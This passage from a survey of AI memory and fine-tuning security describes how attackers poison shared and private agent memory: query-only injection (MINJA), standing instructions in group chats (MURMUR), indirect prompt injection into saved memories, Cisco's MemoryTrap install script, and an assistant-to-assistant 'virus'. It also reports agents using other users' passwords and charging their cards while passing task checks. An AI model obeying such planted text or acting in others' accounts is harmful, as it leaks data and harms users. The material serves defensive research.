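It is less certain how often a tuned model would repeat such a secret. In *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) found that small adapters were less vulnerable to known extraction attacks than some other ways of fine-tuning. But they used much smaller models, and reduced vulnerability isn't enough protection for a list of planned redundancies. A fact that appears in many of the training files is also easier for the model to learn than one that appears once.

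One remedy is to train a separate adapter for each level of access. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman et al., 2024) divides a document collection into groups, trains an adapter on each and loads only the adapters that match the user's permissions. This restores a permission check each time the model is used, and removing one group's data means retraining only one adapter. But each division leaves less data per adapter, and by the shrinkage formula, less data makes separate learning less worthwhile. A company with hundreds of overlapping permission groups could not sensibly train an adapter for each.

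For most companies, it is simpler to use tuning for style and procedure and to keep sensitive facts in files that the assistant looks up live. Microsoft partly supports this approach by recommending ordinary document search for information that changes daily. But it also promotes tuning for expert answers based on a company's documents, where the risk of memorising confidential facts is greater.

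Tenants can also be very large. The accountancy firm EY told Microsoft that it planned to give a tuned tax agent to 75,000 of its staff. Microsoft says that with Frontier Tuning, only people who could see the underlying data can use a model built from it. Accountancy and law firms often have to keep one client's affairs from staff who work for that client's competitors. Besides keeping data inside the company, they need a rule like Microsoft's to work for each client file.

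### One employee can mislead the rest

Separate models still do not protect a company from its own staff, who can do harm through documents as well as ratings. For example, an employee who can edit one of the SharePoint files chosen for training could add a false refund policy to it beforehand.

A few dozen poisoned examples might be enough, as they were for the backdoor in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Those experiments did not involve Copilot, but an employee whose job is writing standard letters could produce that many documents without attracting attention. Honest mistakes spread the same way, so if the chosen folder still contains last year's refund rules, the tuned model may apply them for every colleague who uses it.

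Copilot Tuning's expert review offered some protection because people who knew the subject judged training examples before the model learned from them. Dana's manager would probably notice a wrong refund limit, but would probably miss a slight bias towards one supplier spread over 200 reports that are each reasonable on their own.

Correcting the source file later does not fix the model, because it was trained on the earlier copy. The company has to tune the model again. In the early version of the service, it could not return to a previous version of the model because Microsoft did not yet support model versions. The fault would affect only that company, however.

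### Microsoft's November 2026 announcements

Microsoft returned to tenant-level learning in November 2026, this time for developers who build agents on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a cycle. A developer defines what a good answer looks like, and the software looks for recurring failures in traces, the records of what the agent did in real use. A tool called Agent Optimizer then tests possible fixes. The developer compares the best candidate with the current version and decides whether to release the candidate.

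Agent Optimizer can change an agent's instructions, skills, tools and model settings (Microsoft, *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)*, 2026), and it ranks the changes it proposes (InfoQ, *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents*, 2026). Experts can also rate and comment on individual traces, a feature still in preview (Dotson, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, 2026). Microsoft added Programmed Training for developers who want to change the weights. They write the training procedure, and Foundry supplies the computers.

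Agent Optimizer never changes a working agent automatically. This is stricter than Cursor's shared loop, which could release a new model several times a day. It also suits a single company, where the people who approve a change know the local rules. But each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next round, so a developer could still miss a slow decline like Composer's.

The approval step is most useful when the change is text. Foundry can now learn reusable skills from real conversations, which contain whatever employees and customers typed. If a new skill for handling refunds mentions Mr Lindqvist, a careful developer can see the name and delete it before anyone else's agent loads the skill. A developer who trains a model's weights on the same conversations has no such text to check, so they have to remove the name from the data before training.

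## Agent memory shared between users

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one user's entry in a shared memory store misleads another user when everyone is honest. In the paper's example, several people share an assistant that answers questions about hospital records. One person asks for a count of last year's patients and correctly gets 0. Another asks for the same count but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores that exchange. When a third person asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, the agent wrongly answers 2 and doesn't warn them that it has reused the second person's definition.

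### How one user's rule reaches another

EHRAgent, the hospital assistant in the study, answers a question by writing code that searches a database. It then saves a record of the question, the background knowledge it used and the code. When someone asks a new question, software compares it with the stored ones and gives the agent the four most similar records as worked examples. The records don't show that "past 12 months" was one person's choice, so the agent treats it as the normal way to answer such questions.

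Yang and colleagues also tested a simulated workspace modelled on Slack. The agent there reads the whole history of everyone's messages instead of searching for old records, so a preference that one user expressed stays in its context while it works for others.

The researchers wrote 34 local rules, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later tasks for which it would be wrong. They ran every task with and without the earlier exchange in memory, and repeated this three times. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the exchange, so the exchange probably caused any failures that occurred with it. But they added the whole exchange, not just the rule, so a few failures may have come from having an extra example.

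They sorted the rules into three types:

- A rule about meaning changes how the agent interprets a request. In the workspace, one user accepted that the general channel was only for official announcements, and the agent then posted another user's survey in a smaller channel.
- A data-handling rule changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed the number got "nonzero" instead of 1.
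- A procedural rule changes the method. One user wanted a ranking of common medical procedures that counted each patient once, and the agent used the same method for someone who wanted every procedure counted.

The table shows the percentage of later runs that the earlier exchange spoiled. The number after each arrow is the percentage when a language model rewrote the exchange before the agent saved it. MIMIC-III and eICU are collections of hospital records.

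| Type of rule | MIMIC-III | eICU | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Data handling | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedure | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

These figures show that an agent often misapplies a local rule once it has retrieved it. They don't show how often this happens in real services, because the researchers invented the rules, chose later tasks related to them and used one older model, GPT-4o. In the hospital tests, the store held only five records and the agent retrieved four of them, so it almost always received the misleading one. With thousands of records in the store, it would often retrieve others instead. For example, if an agent retrieved an unsuitable local rule for 5 per cent of questions and got 60 per cent of those wrong, 3 per cent of all its answers would be wrong for this reason.

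Users would have trouble noticing many of these errors. On eICU, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, the agent gave no answer in 41 per cent of failures, so users could at least see that something was wrong.

### Cleaning entries before saving them

The rewriting step keeps the general task and removes personal preferences, local definitions and one-off instructions. If the language model can't separate the two, the agent saves nothing. This worked well in the workspace because the rules existed only as sentences, so once the model deleted a sentence, the agent could no longer follow that rule.

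The rewriting worked less well in the hospital tests because the user's preference was also in the saved code, which was left largely unchanged. For example, one user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, instead of comparing the last reading with the first. The rewriting removed the user's preference from the text but kept the code. A later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of −1.

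Some rules are easier to find in code than others. Rounding a cost takes a single function call, which a better cleaning tool could detect and remove. A procedure can affect the whole program, including which tables it combines and in what order, so there may be no single line to delete. Cleaning reduced procedural errors least on MIMIC-III, from 44 to 41 per cent.

How much the agent relies on old code also matters. Cleaning nearly eliminated data-handling errors on eICU but left 47 per cent on MIMIC-III, although the rules were similar. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MIMIC-III's 17-table database. More than half of its questions require combining at least three tables, so the agent copies more of the stored solution.

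If the support assistant in Dana's example saved only written notes, cleaning them could probably remove her £200 refund limit before the hotel group's clerks received them. But if it also saved a script that sends larger refunds to a manager, the script would still do that after cleaning deleted her sentence. Yang and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. This is safer, but it gives up some of the saved work that makes a shared store useful.

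### Poisoning a store by asking questions

The same write and read steps allow deliberate attacks. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called MINJA. The attacker has an ordinary account on a service whose users share a memory store, and cannot edit the store directly or change anyone else's questions. MINJA uses only the attacker's own conversations with the agent, unlike attacks that enter through documents or web pages.

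Suppose the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation for why the agent should look under B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the question and its own reasoning to memory. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. Each time, the agent retrieves its earlier records as examples, so it keeps looking under B. Eventually the memory contains records in which an ordinary question about A leads to B's data. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and answers with B's data.

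Storing only answers that the user approves would not prevent this, because the attacker is the user in these conversations and can approve the bad answers.

Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In most tests, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 unrelated questions from other users. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attack questions produced a malicious record, and the agent followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8 per cent of other users' questions about the target. Success ranged from 57 per cent for swapping patients in MIMIC-III to 98.9 per cent for swapping products in an online shop. In the hospital and shop tests, accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed.

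### Do fuller stores and newer models resist it?

The stores in these tests were nearly empty at the start, which helps the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with six legitimate records already in the store, two of them about the target patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62 per cent to below 7 per cent. The agent retrieved only three records for each question, and genuine questions about the same patient usually matched more closely than the attacker's.

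When the researchers let the agent retrieve ten records, success rose to 38 per cent. The store probably held only those ten, six legitimate records and four attack questions. They tested only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply widely. But as with poisoned ratings, honest data probably helps mainly when it concerns the topic under attack, and even a hospital with millions of records may have very few about a new patient.

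*MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) tested attacks under harder conditions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, their memory stores held between 2,000 and about 5,800 legitimate records, and a language model screened each candidate entry for signs of an attack. MINJA became less effective as legitimate records accumulated, and the screening caught up to 83.3 per cent of its entries.

A new attack by the same team did much better, with a success rate of up to 90.7 per cent, and the screening caught at most 7.4 per cent of its entries. The attacker first asks the agent questions that lead it to reveal what other users have asked, which shows the kinds of question likely to come up again. The attacker then places a limited number of poisoned records close to those questions. Each record presents the false claim as a fact about the database rather than as an instruction, so a filter that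 looks for suspicious instructions usually misses it.

A fuller store and a newer model therefore don't reliably protect against an attacker who has planned for them. However, the new attack depends on the agent repeating other users' questions, which is already cross-user leakage. Preventing that leakage would also make the poisoning harder.

The success rates are hard to compare. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cautions that studies in this field use different procedures and calculate percentages from different totals. The 90.7 per cent figure is the best result of one attack, while 76.8 per cent is the average of another. Neither retest used the largest commercial models.

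Screening can miss attacks and flag harmless questions. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly what kind of substitution to look for, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions in the MIMIC-III test but none in the shop test. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 attack questions in the shop test, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III questions.

Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one of them a perfect score. If an attacker's explanation is convincing enough for a model to follow, the model may also give it a high trust score.

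A poisoned record in shared memory may mislead agents more often than a live argument does. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes tests in which several AI agents, rather than several people, shared a memory. With Gemma4-31B, existing attacks, in which a malicious agent argued for a wrong answer during the discussion, succeeded at most 8.9 per cent of the time. A poisoned record from an earlier task succeeded in 49 to 65 per cent of cases with a basic memory system and 15 to 19 per cent with a more elaborate one, although no malicious agent took part in the later task.

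### Standing instructions in a group chat

An attacker can also poison a shared conversation when the agent has no search-based memory. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that serve many people in one workspace and keep a common history. In its example, the attacker tells the agent that all reminders should include a certain link for more information. The agent accepts this as a group policy and includes the link when someone else later asks for a reminder.

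Many defences against malicious instructions rely on separating the user's requests from text in documents, which the agent should not obey. That separation doesn't help when a group shares an agent, because every member is allowed to give it instructions. Developers may also miss the problem because existing memory systems and benchmarks are built around a single user, as Yang, Lai and colleagues point out in *GroupMemBench*.

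Patlan and colleagues adapted existing tests of airline bookings, office work and Slack tasks, and used a language model to play the users. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's instruction while serving someone else, averaged over the three settings. The last column gives the results with a filter from the security company Protect AI that checks incoming messages.

| Model | Attack success | With the filter |
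|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |

The more capable models were easier for another user to attack, probably because they are better at remembering and following instructions. They had already learned to resist the older kind of attack, which hides instructions in material the model reads. In the Slack tasks, that older attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when the instructions came from another user.

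One message could also affect many people. When the agent worked on five tasks for different groups, most successful attacks affected at least four of them, even though the attacker had stopped sending messages.

The researchers then attacked two real agents from accounts they controlled. Continua, an assistant for group chats, had safeguards against this kind of transfer between users, but the researchers got around them and made it put a malicious link in another user's reminder. They also made ElizaOS, an agent framework used with cryptocurrency, send funds to another user's account. These demonstrations show that the attack can work on released products, but they don't measure how often it would succeed.

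Patlan and colleagues' defence used a small language model to group users by task and showed the agent only the relevant group's history. No attacks succeeded against it in any of the three settings. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 66.7 per cent of Slack tasks, down from 81.3 per cent without the defence, partly because the grouping sometimes hid messages that the agent needed. Completion fell slightly in the airline tests and rose slightly in the office tests. The defence cannot stop an attacker in the same group as the victim. For Dana's assistant, it could keep a dishonest hotel clerk away from the retailer's conversations, but not a dishonest colleague on Dana's own refund case.

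### Using another person's password

A shared store can also hold usernames and passwords, which an agent may use to act in the wrong person's account. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this in October 2026 in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users and working accounts for shopping, email and payments. Nobody in their main tests was trying to cause harm. They divided the risk into three steps:

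Pr(harm) = Pr(exposed) × Pr(used | exposed) × Pr(account changed | used)

The agent has to receive another person's login, use it, and then change something in that person's account. The formula counts only changes, so it leaves out an agent that just reads someone else's email.

The researchers put notes of 763 past logins from all the users in one store and gave the agent the five notes that best matched each task. For 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required, these notes included another user's login, but the agents seldom used it. A DeepSeek model used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with the second kind of note.

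In a deliberately risky test, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as the user's. Seven models each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 31 and changed the other person's account in 15 of those. Every run exposed the login, so the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43 per cent, for that model.

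This situation can arise without a researcher removing anything. In a further test with ordinary retrieval, the service gave DeepSeek only the best-matching note and presented it as the user's own record. DeepSeek used another person's login in 34 to 36 of 60 runs. In the risky case, keeping the user's own login in memory as well reduced misuse from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet.

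A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task can miss the harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. In one, DeepSeek bought the earbuds the user asked for, but paid with another person's saved card and sent them to that person's address.

### Does naming the owner help?

The researchers changed only the text around the wrong login. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model used the login. A record lists the username and password under a heading for the user's own earlier sessions. A session note is a sentence about an earlier login, and the named version includes the account owner's name.

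| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner's name at the end | Session note, no owner | Session note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns are the clearest comparison because the notes differ only in the names. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305, including runs from an earlier set of tasks. It also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just comparing the owner's name with the username.

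The position or wording of the label seems to matter too. A name at the end of a record barely affected Sonnet, but an owner field at the beginning cut its misuse from 28 runs to 3. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins helped less, with misuse in 25 runs.

Naming the owner in session notes had a small drawback. When memory held only the user's own correct logins, models given these notes completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than models with no memory. They also looked up passwords more often instead of using the stored ones. When a record began with an owner field, DeepSeek and Sonnet used stored passwords about as often as with an ordinary record.

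A label only helps if it is correct. When the researchers labelled another person's login with the current user's name, DeepSeek misused it in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19, even with session notes. With the owner field, misuse rose to 32 and 30 runs. The service therefore has to take the owner's name from the signed-in account when it saves the entry, not from anything said in the conversation. Even when the label is correct, an unverified claim of permission can lead a model to use someone else's login. After the researchers added such a claim to the prompt, DeepSeek used the named person's account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8.

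So and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to separate storage for each user. Only separate storage removed exposure completely. Their results come mainly from one simulation. Shared memory did not change how often DeepSeek accessed another customer's data in a smaller test, where an online shop required customers to prove their identity before the agent acted.

Passwords are also easy to label because each belongs to one person. For most lessons, the author's name is not enough, because a note labelled "Dana" doesn't show which parts of her correction apply outside the retailer.

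## Attacks on memory kept for one user

Separate memory stores prevent one user from planting an entry that another user's assistant will later read, but an assistant can still save false information to its own user's store. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that even when memory is strictly isolated, an attacker can put malicious text in a web page, shared document or email and wait for the victim's assistant to read it. The attacker needs no account on the service and no direct access to the victim's store.

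Suppose an attacker hacks a supplier's account and uses it to email the retailer a delivery schedule. Dana asks her assistant to summarise the schedule. Text in the file leads the assistant to save a note that the retailer always copies refund confirmations to an outside address. The summary looks normal. Weeks later, Dana asks for help with a refund, the assistant reads its note, and Mr Lindqvist's details go to the attacker.

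Security researchers call an attack that uses such hidden instructions "indirect prompt injection". Its effect usually ends with the session if the assistant has no memory, but a note saved to memory can bring the effect back in any later session in which the assistant reads it.

### How often assistants saved and used false memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (May 2026) studied an attacker who can change one document but can't see the user's memory or take part in later conversations. They made 700 tests by pairing false memories with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and program code. In 500 tests, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, such as a favourite brand of drink. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as uploading exported files to an outside address.

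The researchers looked for a single attack wording that would work with any document and any false memory. One language model proposed versions, and another explained why they had failed. The researchers then chose the version that worked best on assistants they had not used in the search.

The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. The table gives percentages for assistants that decide for themselves what to save.

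| Model | Saved, preferences | Saved, actions | Used once retrieved, preferences | Used once retrieved, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

The last two columns cover later conversations on a related topic. The researchers tested this stage separately, with the false memories already stored, so Claude has a high figure for actions even though it rarely saved such memories itself.

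The attack's success depended heavily on topic. The memory software retrieved the false entry in 90 to 98 per cent of related conversations and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. The full attack worked in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations for preferences and 3 to 66 per cent for actions, depending on the model, but in at most 5 per cent of unrelated conversations. A false note about refunds would therefore have little effect until Dana asked about refunds, which she does every day in her job.

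Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in simulation, so the results show that the problem exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. Rates were also generally lower when a separate program selected what to save after each conversation. For GPT-5.5, they fell to 75 per cent for preferences and 46.5 per cent for actions.

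### Telling the assistant to be careful

The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to form memories from outside documents. With a basic version of this instruction, Gemini saved none of the false preferences, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8 per cent. An automatically refined version reduced the share saved to 6.2 per cent or less for every model. When the researchers reran their attack search against the defence, Kimi's share rose to 64.6 per cent.

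Another defence puts markers around outside text and reminds the assistant not to save anything from inside them. The results varied by model. When this defence was combined with the simple instruction, four of the six models saved less than 4 per cent of the false preferences, but GPT-5.4 still saved up to 26 per cent and DeepSeek up to 68 per cent.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), none of the tested defences stopped an agent from saving the malicious rule, and results differed only in whether the agent later carried it out. The developer had told the agent, in the memory tool's description, to save the organisation's rules. The malicious document presented its instruction as one of those rules, so the agent was doing what its developer had asked when it saved the instruction.

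### The same attack on different memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent works through a series of tasks in an area such as banking or travel. The researchers add malicious text once to one tool's output, then check whether the agent does what the attacker wanted in later tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did so at least once.

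| Memory system | What it keeps | Plain attack | Attack tuned to the system | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46 | 71 | 31 |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 25 | 30 | 13 |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that the agent always sees | 17 | 51 | 0 |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 39 | 67 | 45 |

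Four of the systems almost always saved some form of the malicious text, so the differences arose mostly after storage. In one run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short statements about relations, which omitted the instruction. Mem0 reduces each session to a few facts, often dropping the instruction.

The runs in the last column started with about 48 ordinary conversations already in memory. They also mixed tasks from four areas, so the column isn't directly comparable with the others. In every system, the agent retrieved the malicious text less often than in similar mixed runs that started with an empty memory. In Letta, the rate fell from 56 to 8 per cent. Harmless entries can be retrieved instead of the false one, but they gave too little protection in Memora.

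The false entry could also multiply inside one user's store. When the agent acted on it, the memory system sometimes saved a record of that session, which became a second copy. The agent retrieved both in later tasks, and deleting the original would have left the copy in the store.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, found that no memory system was always safer. They tested four systems with two agent programs and three models, using malicious content from both users' messages and files. On average, 84 per cent of the malicious entries persisted and 50 per cent of the attacks succeeded completely. Replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 reduced the share of successful attacks in one agent program. In the other, running the model MiniMax-M3, it raised that share from 35 to 49 per cent. A provider therefore has to test the exact combination of memory system, agent program and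 model it plans to run.

### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a more forceful attack on private memory, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of them calls it MemoryTrap and describes it in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for OWASP, a software security organisation.

In one demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to set up a project downloaded from the internet. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One package contains a script that runs during installation. The script overwrites the memory files of all the user's projects and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters every later prompt. It also changes how the program starts, so that memory comes back on even if the user has turned it off.

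Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into its system prompt, where the model gave them high authority. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret access key, the poisoned agent recommended putting it in the project's shared source code and gave no warning.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the user of a machine, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This boundary is reasonable in one sense, because a malicious script that can edit memory files can usually also steal or delete other files. But the user approved a routine installation and had no reason to expect it to change the agent's advice on other projects.

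MemoryTrap ran code, whereas the attacks in *Hidden in Memory* only required the assistant to read a document. Its script changed the files directly, so a filter on what the agent chooses to save would not have stopped it. In an April 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory can spread to other users. However, Cisco's published demonstration covers only one user's machine.

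### From one private assistant to the next

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) gives direct evidence of spread between users, though only in simulation. Each user has an assistant with private memory and files. The assistants can't message each other. They only read, write and edit documents when their users ask, and the users pass some of those documents on.

An attacker plants text in one document. An assistant reads it and saves to memory a false claim and an instruction to include both in future documents. When its user later asks for an unrelated report, the assistant adds the claim and the instruction to it. A colleague's assistant then reads the report, saves both to its own memory, and spreads them in the same way.

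The researchers ran this in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people. They counted an assistant as infected if its memory contained the false belief. The first infected assistant is hop 1, an assistant infected by the first one's documents is hop 2, and so on. The chance of continuing is their estimate of how often a chain that reaches one hop goes on to the next, corrected for simulations that ended too early.

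| Model | Assistants infected | Reached hop 2 | Reached hop 4 | Chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

In three larger simulations with 30 people and three poisoned documents, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running Luna and 90 to 100 per cent of those running gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek. The longest chain had eight hops.

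These results depend on the assistants saving what they read without any check and being able to send files to an outside server run by the attacker. Each infected assistant sent its new documents to that server, which returned them with a fresh copy of the malicious text so that errors did not build up from hop to hop. The server also received a copy of almost everything the infected assistants wrote.

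The attack was much weaker without the server. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one document infected 21 per cent of assistants, and 12 per cent of runs reached hop 3. This count is stricter than the table's because an assistant counted as infected only if it also saved the instruction to pass the text on. Most chains ended because an infected assistant left the malicious text out of its next document.

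The attacker also has to find wording that works, which took 109 trial runs and less than $2 of model use for gpt-oss-120b, and 4,002 runs and about $200 for Luna. The researchers stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, before meeting their standard for success, and did not try the strongest models available. The higher cost for Luna suggests that better models make the attack harder to develop, though $200 would not deter a serious attacker.

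### When an attack keeps growing

Suppose each infected assistant's documents reach *k* other assistants, and a proportion *p* of those contacts leads to a new infection. Each infected assistant then infects *pk* others on average, so the attack grows only when *pk* is above 1. Starting from one infection, the *n*th step produces about (*pk*)ⁿ new ones. With *k* = 4, the eighth step produces about 4.3 new infections if *p* is 0.3 (*pk* = 1.2), but only about 0.17 if *p* is 0.2 (*pk* = 0.8).

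The 71 to 98 per cent in the table give the chance that a chain reaches at least one more assistant. Most documents have several possible readers, so these figures are not values of *p*. Other results from the study allow a rough estimate of *p*. Infected Luna assistants copied the false belief into roughly 40 per cent of the documents they wrote, and a clean Luna assistant that read such a document adopted the belief 69 per cent of the time. That makes *p* a little under 0.3 for Luna, so growth needs between three and four readers per assistant. For DeepSeek, *p* is about 0.85, and slightly more than one reader is enough.

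In the larger simulations, an average of 3.6 other assistants read each assistant's documents, which puts even Luna near the threshold. The measured figures fit this fairly well. When the model was Luna, assistants infected early infected an average of 1.3 others, compared with up to 2.1 for the other models. These averages later fell below 1 because few clean assistants were left.

Assistants varied widely around these averages. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69 per cent of the spread. One widely read document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the false belief again from the document.

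The formula also implies that an imperfect defence can make the attack shrink. If each infection causes 2.1 more, a check that stops slightly over half of them is enough, provided the attacker doesn't adapt to it. Real offices may have a very different *k*, because the researchers designed their document-sharing networks so that the attack could eventually reach everyone, and all the assistants in a simulation ran the same model.

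### Separate stores, common sources

Separate stores remove the direct path between users. A false note in Dana's store never appears in a hotel clerk's session, though it could if their companies shared a store. It also doesn't change the model's weights for everyone, as poisoned ratings can. An attack that targets only Dana affects other people only if she passes on something her assistant wrote.

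Separate memories don't limit the number of users affected when an attacker alters a source that many people read. Staff at three companies might ask their assistants to check the same payment tool's help page. If an attacker alters that page and half of 10,000 readers' assistants save the same false note, 5,000 private stores contain it. The number of users affected then depends on how many people read the page, however carefully the provider separates their memories.

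None of these studies measured an attack on that scale. But Pulipaka and colleagues used the same wording across hundreds of documents and six models, so an attacker would not need to know anything about individual readers.

### Tracking where an entry came from

A more systematic defence records the origin of each entry and limits what the assistant can do with entries from outside. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence and three simpler rules on an email assistant. In the attack, one malicious email plants an instruction to forward whatever the user later says about money, health or other sensitive topics. The table shows results after 100 harmless sessions for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches past conversations.

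| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing from a session that read email | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Track origin and block sending | 0% | 71% |

In the last row, the software labels as untrusted anything saved after the assistant has read email. If a session reads email or retrieves an untrusted entry, the assistant can't send messages for the rest of it. Das and colleagues proved that this blocks the attack as long as the labels stay attached to the information everywhere it goes. The loss of usefulness is greater than the average indicates, because the assistant can no longer read an email and reply to it, which is much of what people want from an email assistant.

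Defences that use an entry's origin less strictly have had mixed results. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements making up 1.2 per cent of a memory store reduced the accuracy of answers from 85 to 30 per cent. A content filter rejected none of the 360 false entries, which contained no instructions for it to detect. Ranking trusted entries higher worked no better than no defence. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that a trust threshold cut the success rate of planted instructions from about 80 per cent to zero, although attackers regained some success by forging an entry's origin.

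*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checks a memory before the assistant saves it. Asked whether the memory contained instructions to the assistant, the classifier caught all 104 infected examples but also flagged all 24 legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering. Asked whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, it still caught the infected examples and wrongly flagged only 4 of the 24. It is much less useful against plain false beliefs, and caught only one of five with the first question.

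These checks can add little overhead. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured several defences when nobody was attacking. Checking origins added no tokens, and four defences together added 4.5 per cent, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But the origin check never blocked anything in those tests. For an email assistant, which gets much of its useful information from outside, Das and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the drawbacks.

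### Asking before an entry is used

A service can also hold an entry until someone approves it. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for agent memory, has this option, but it is off by default.

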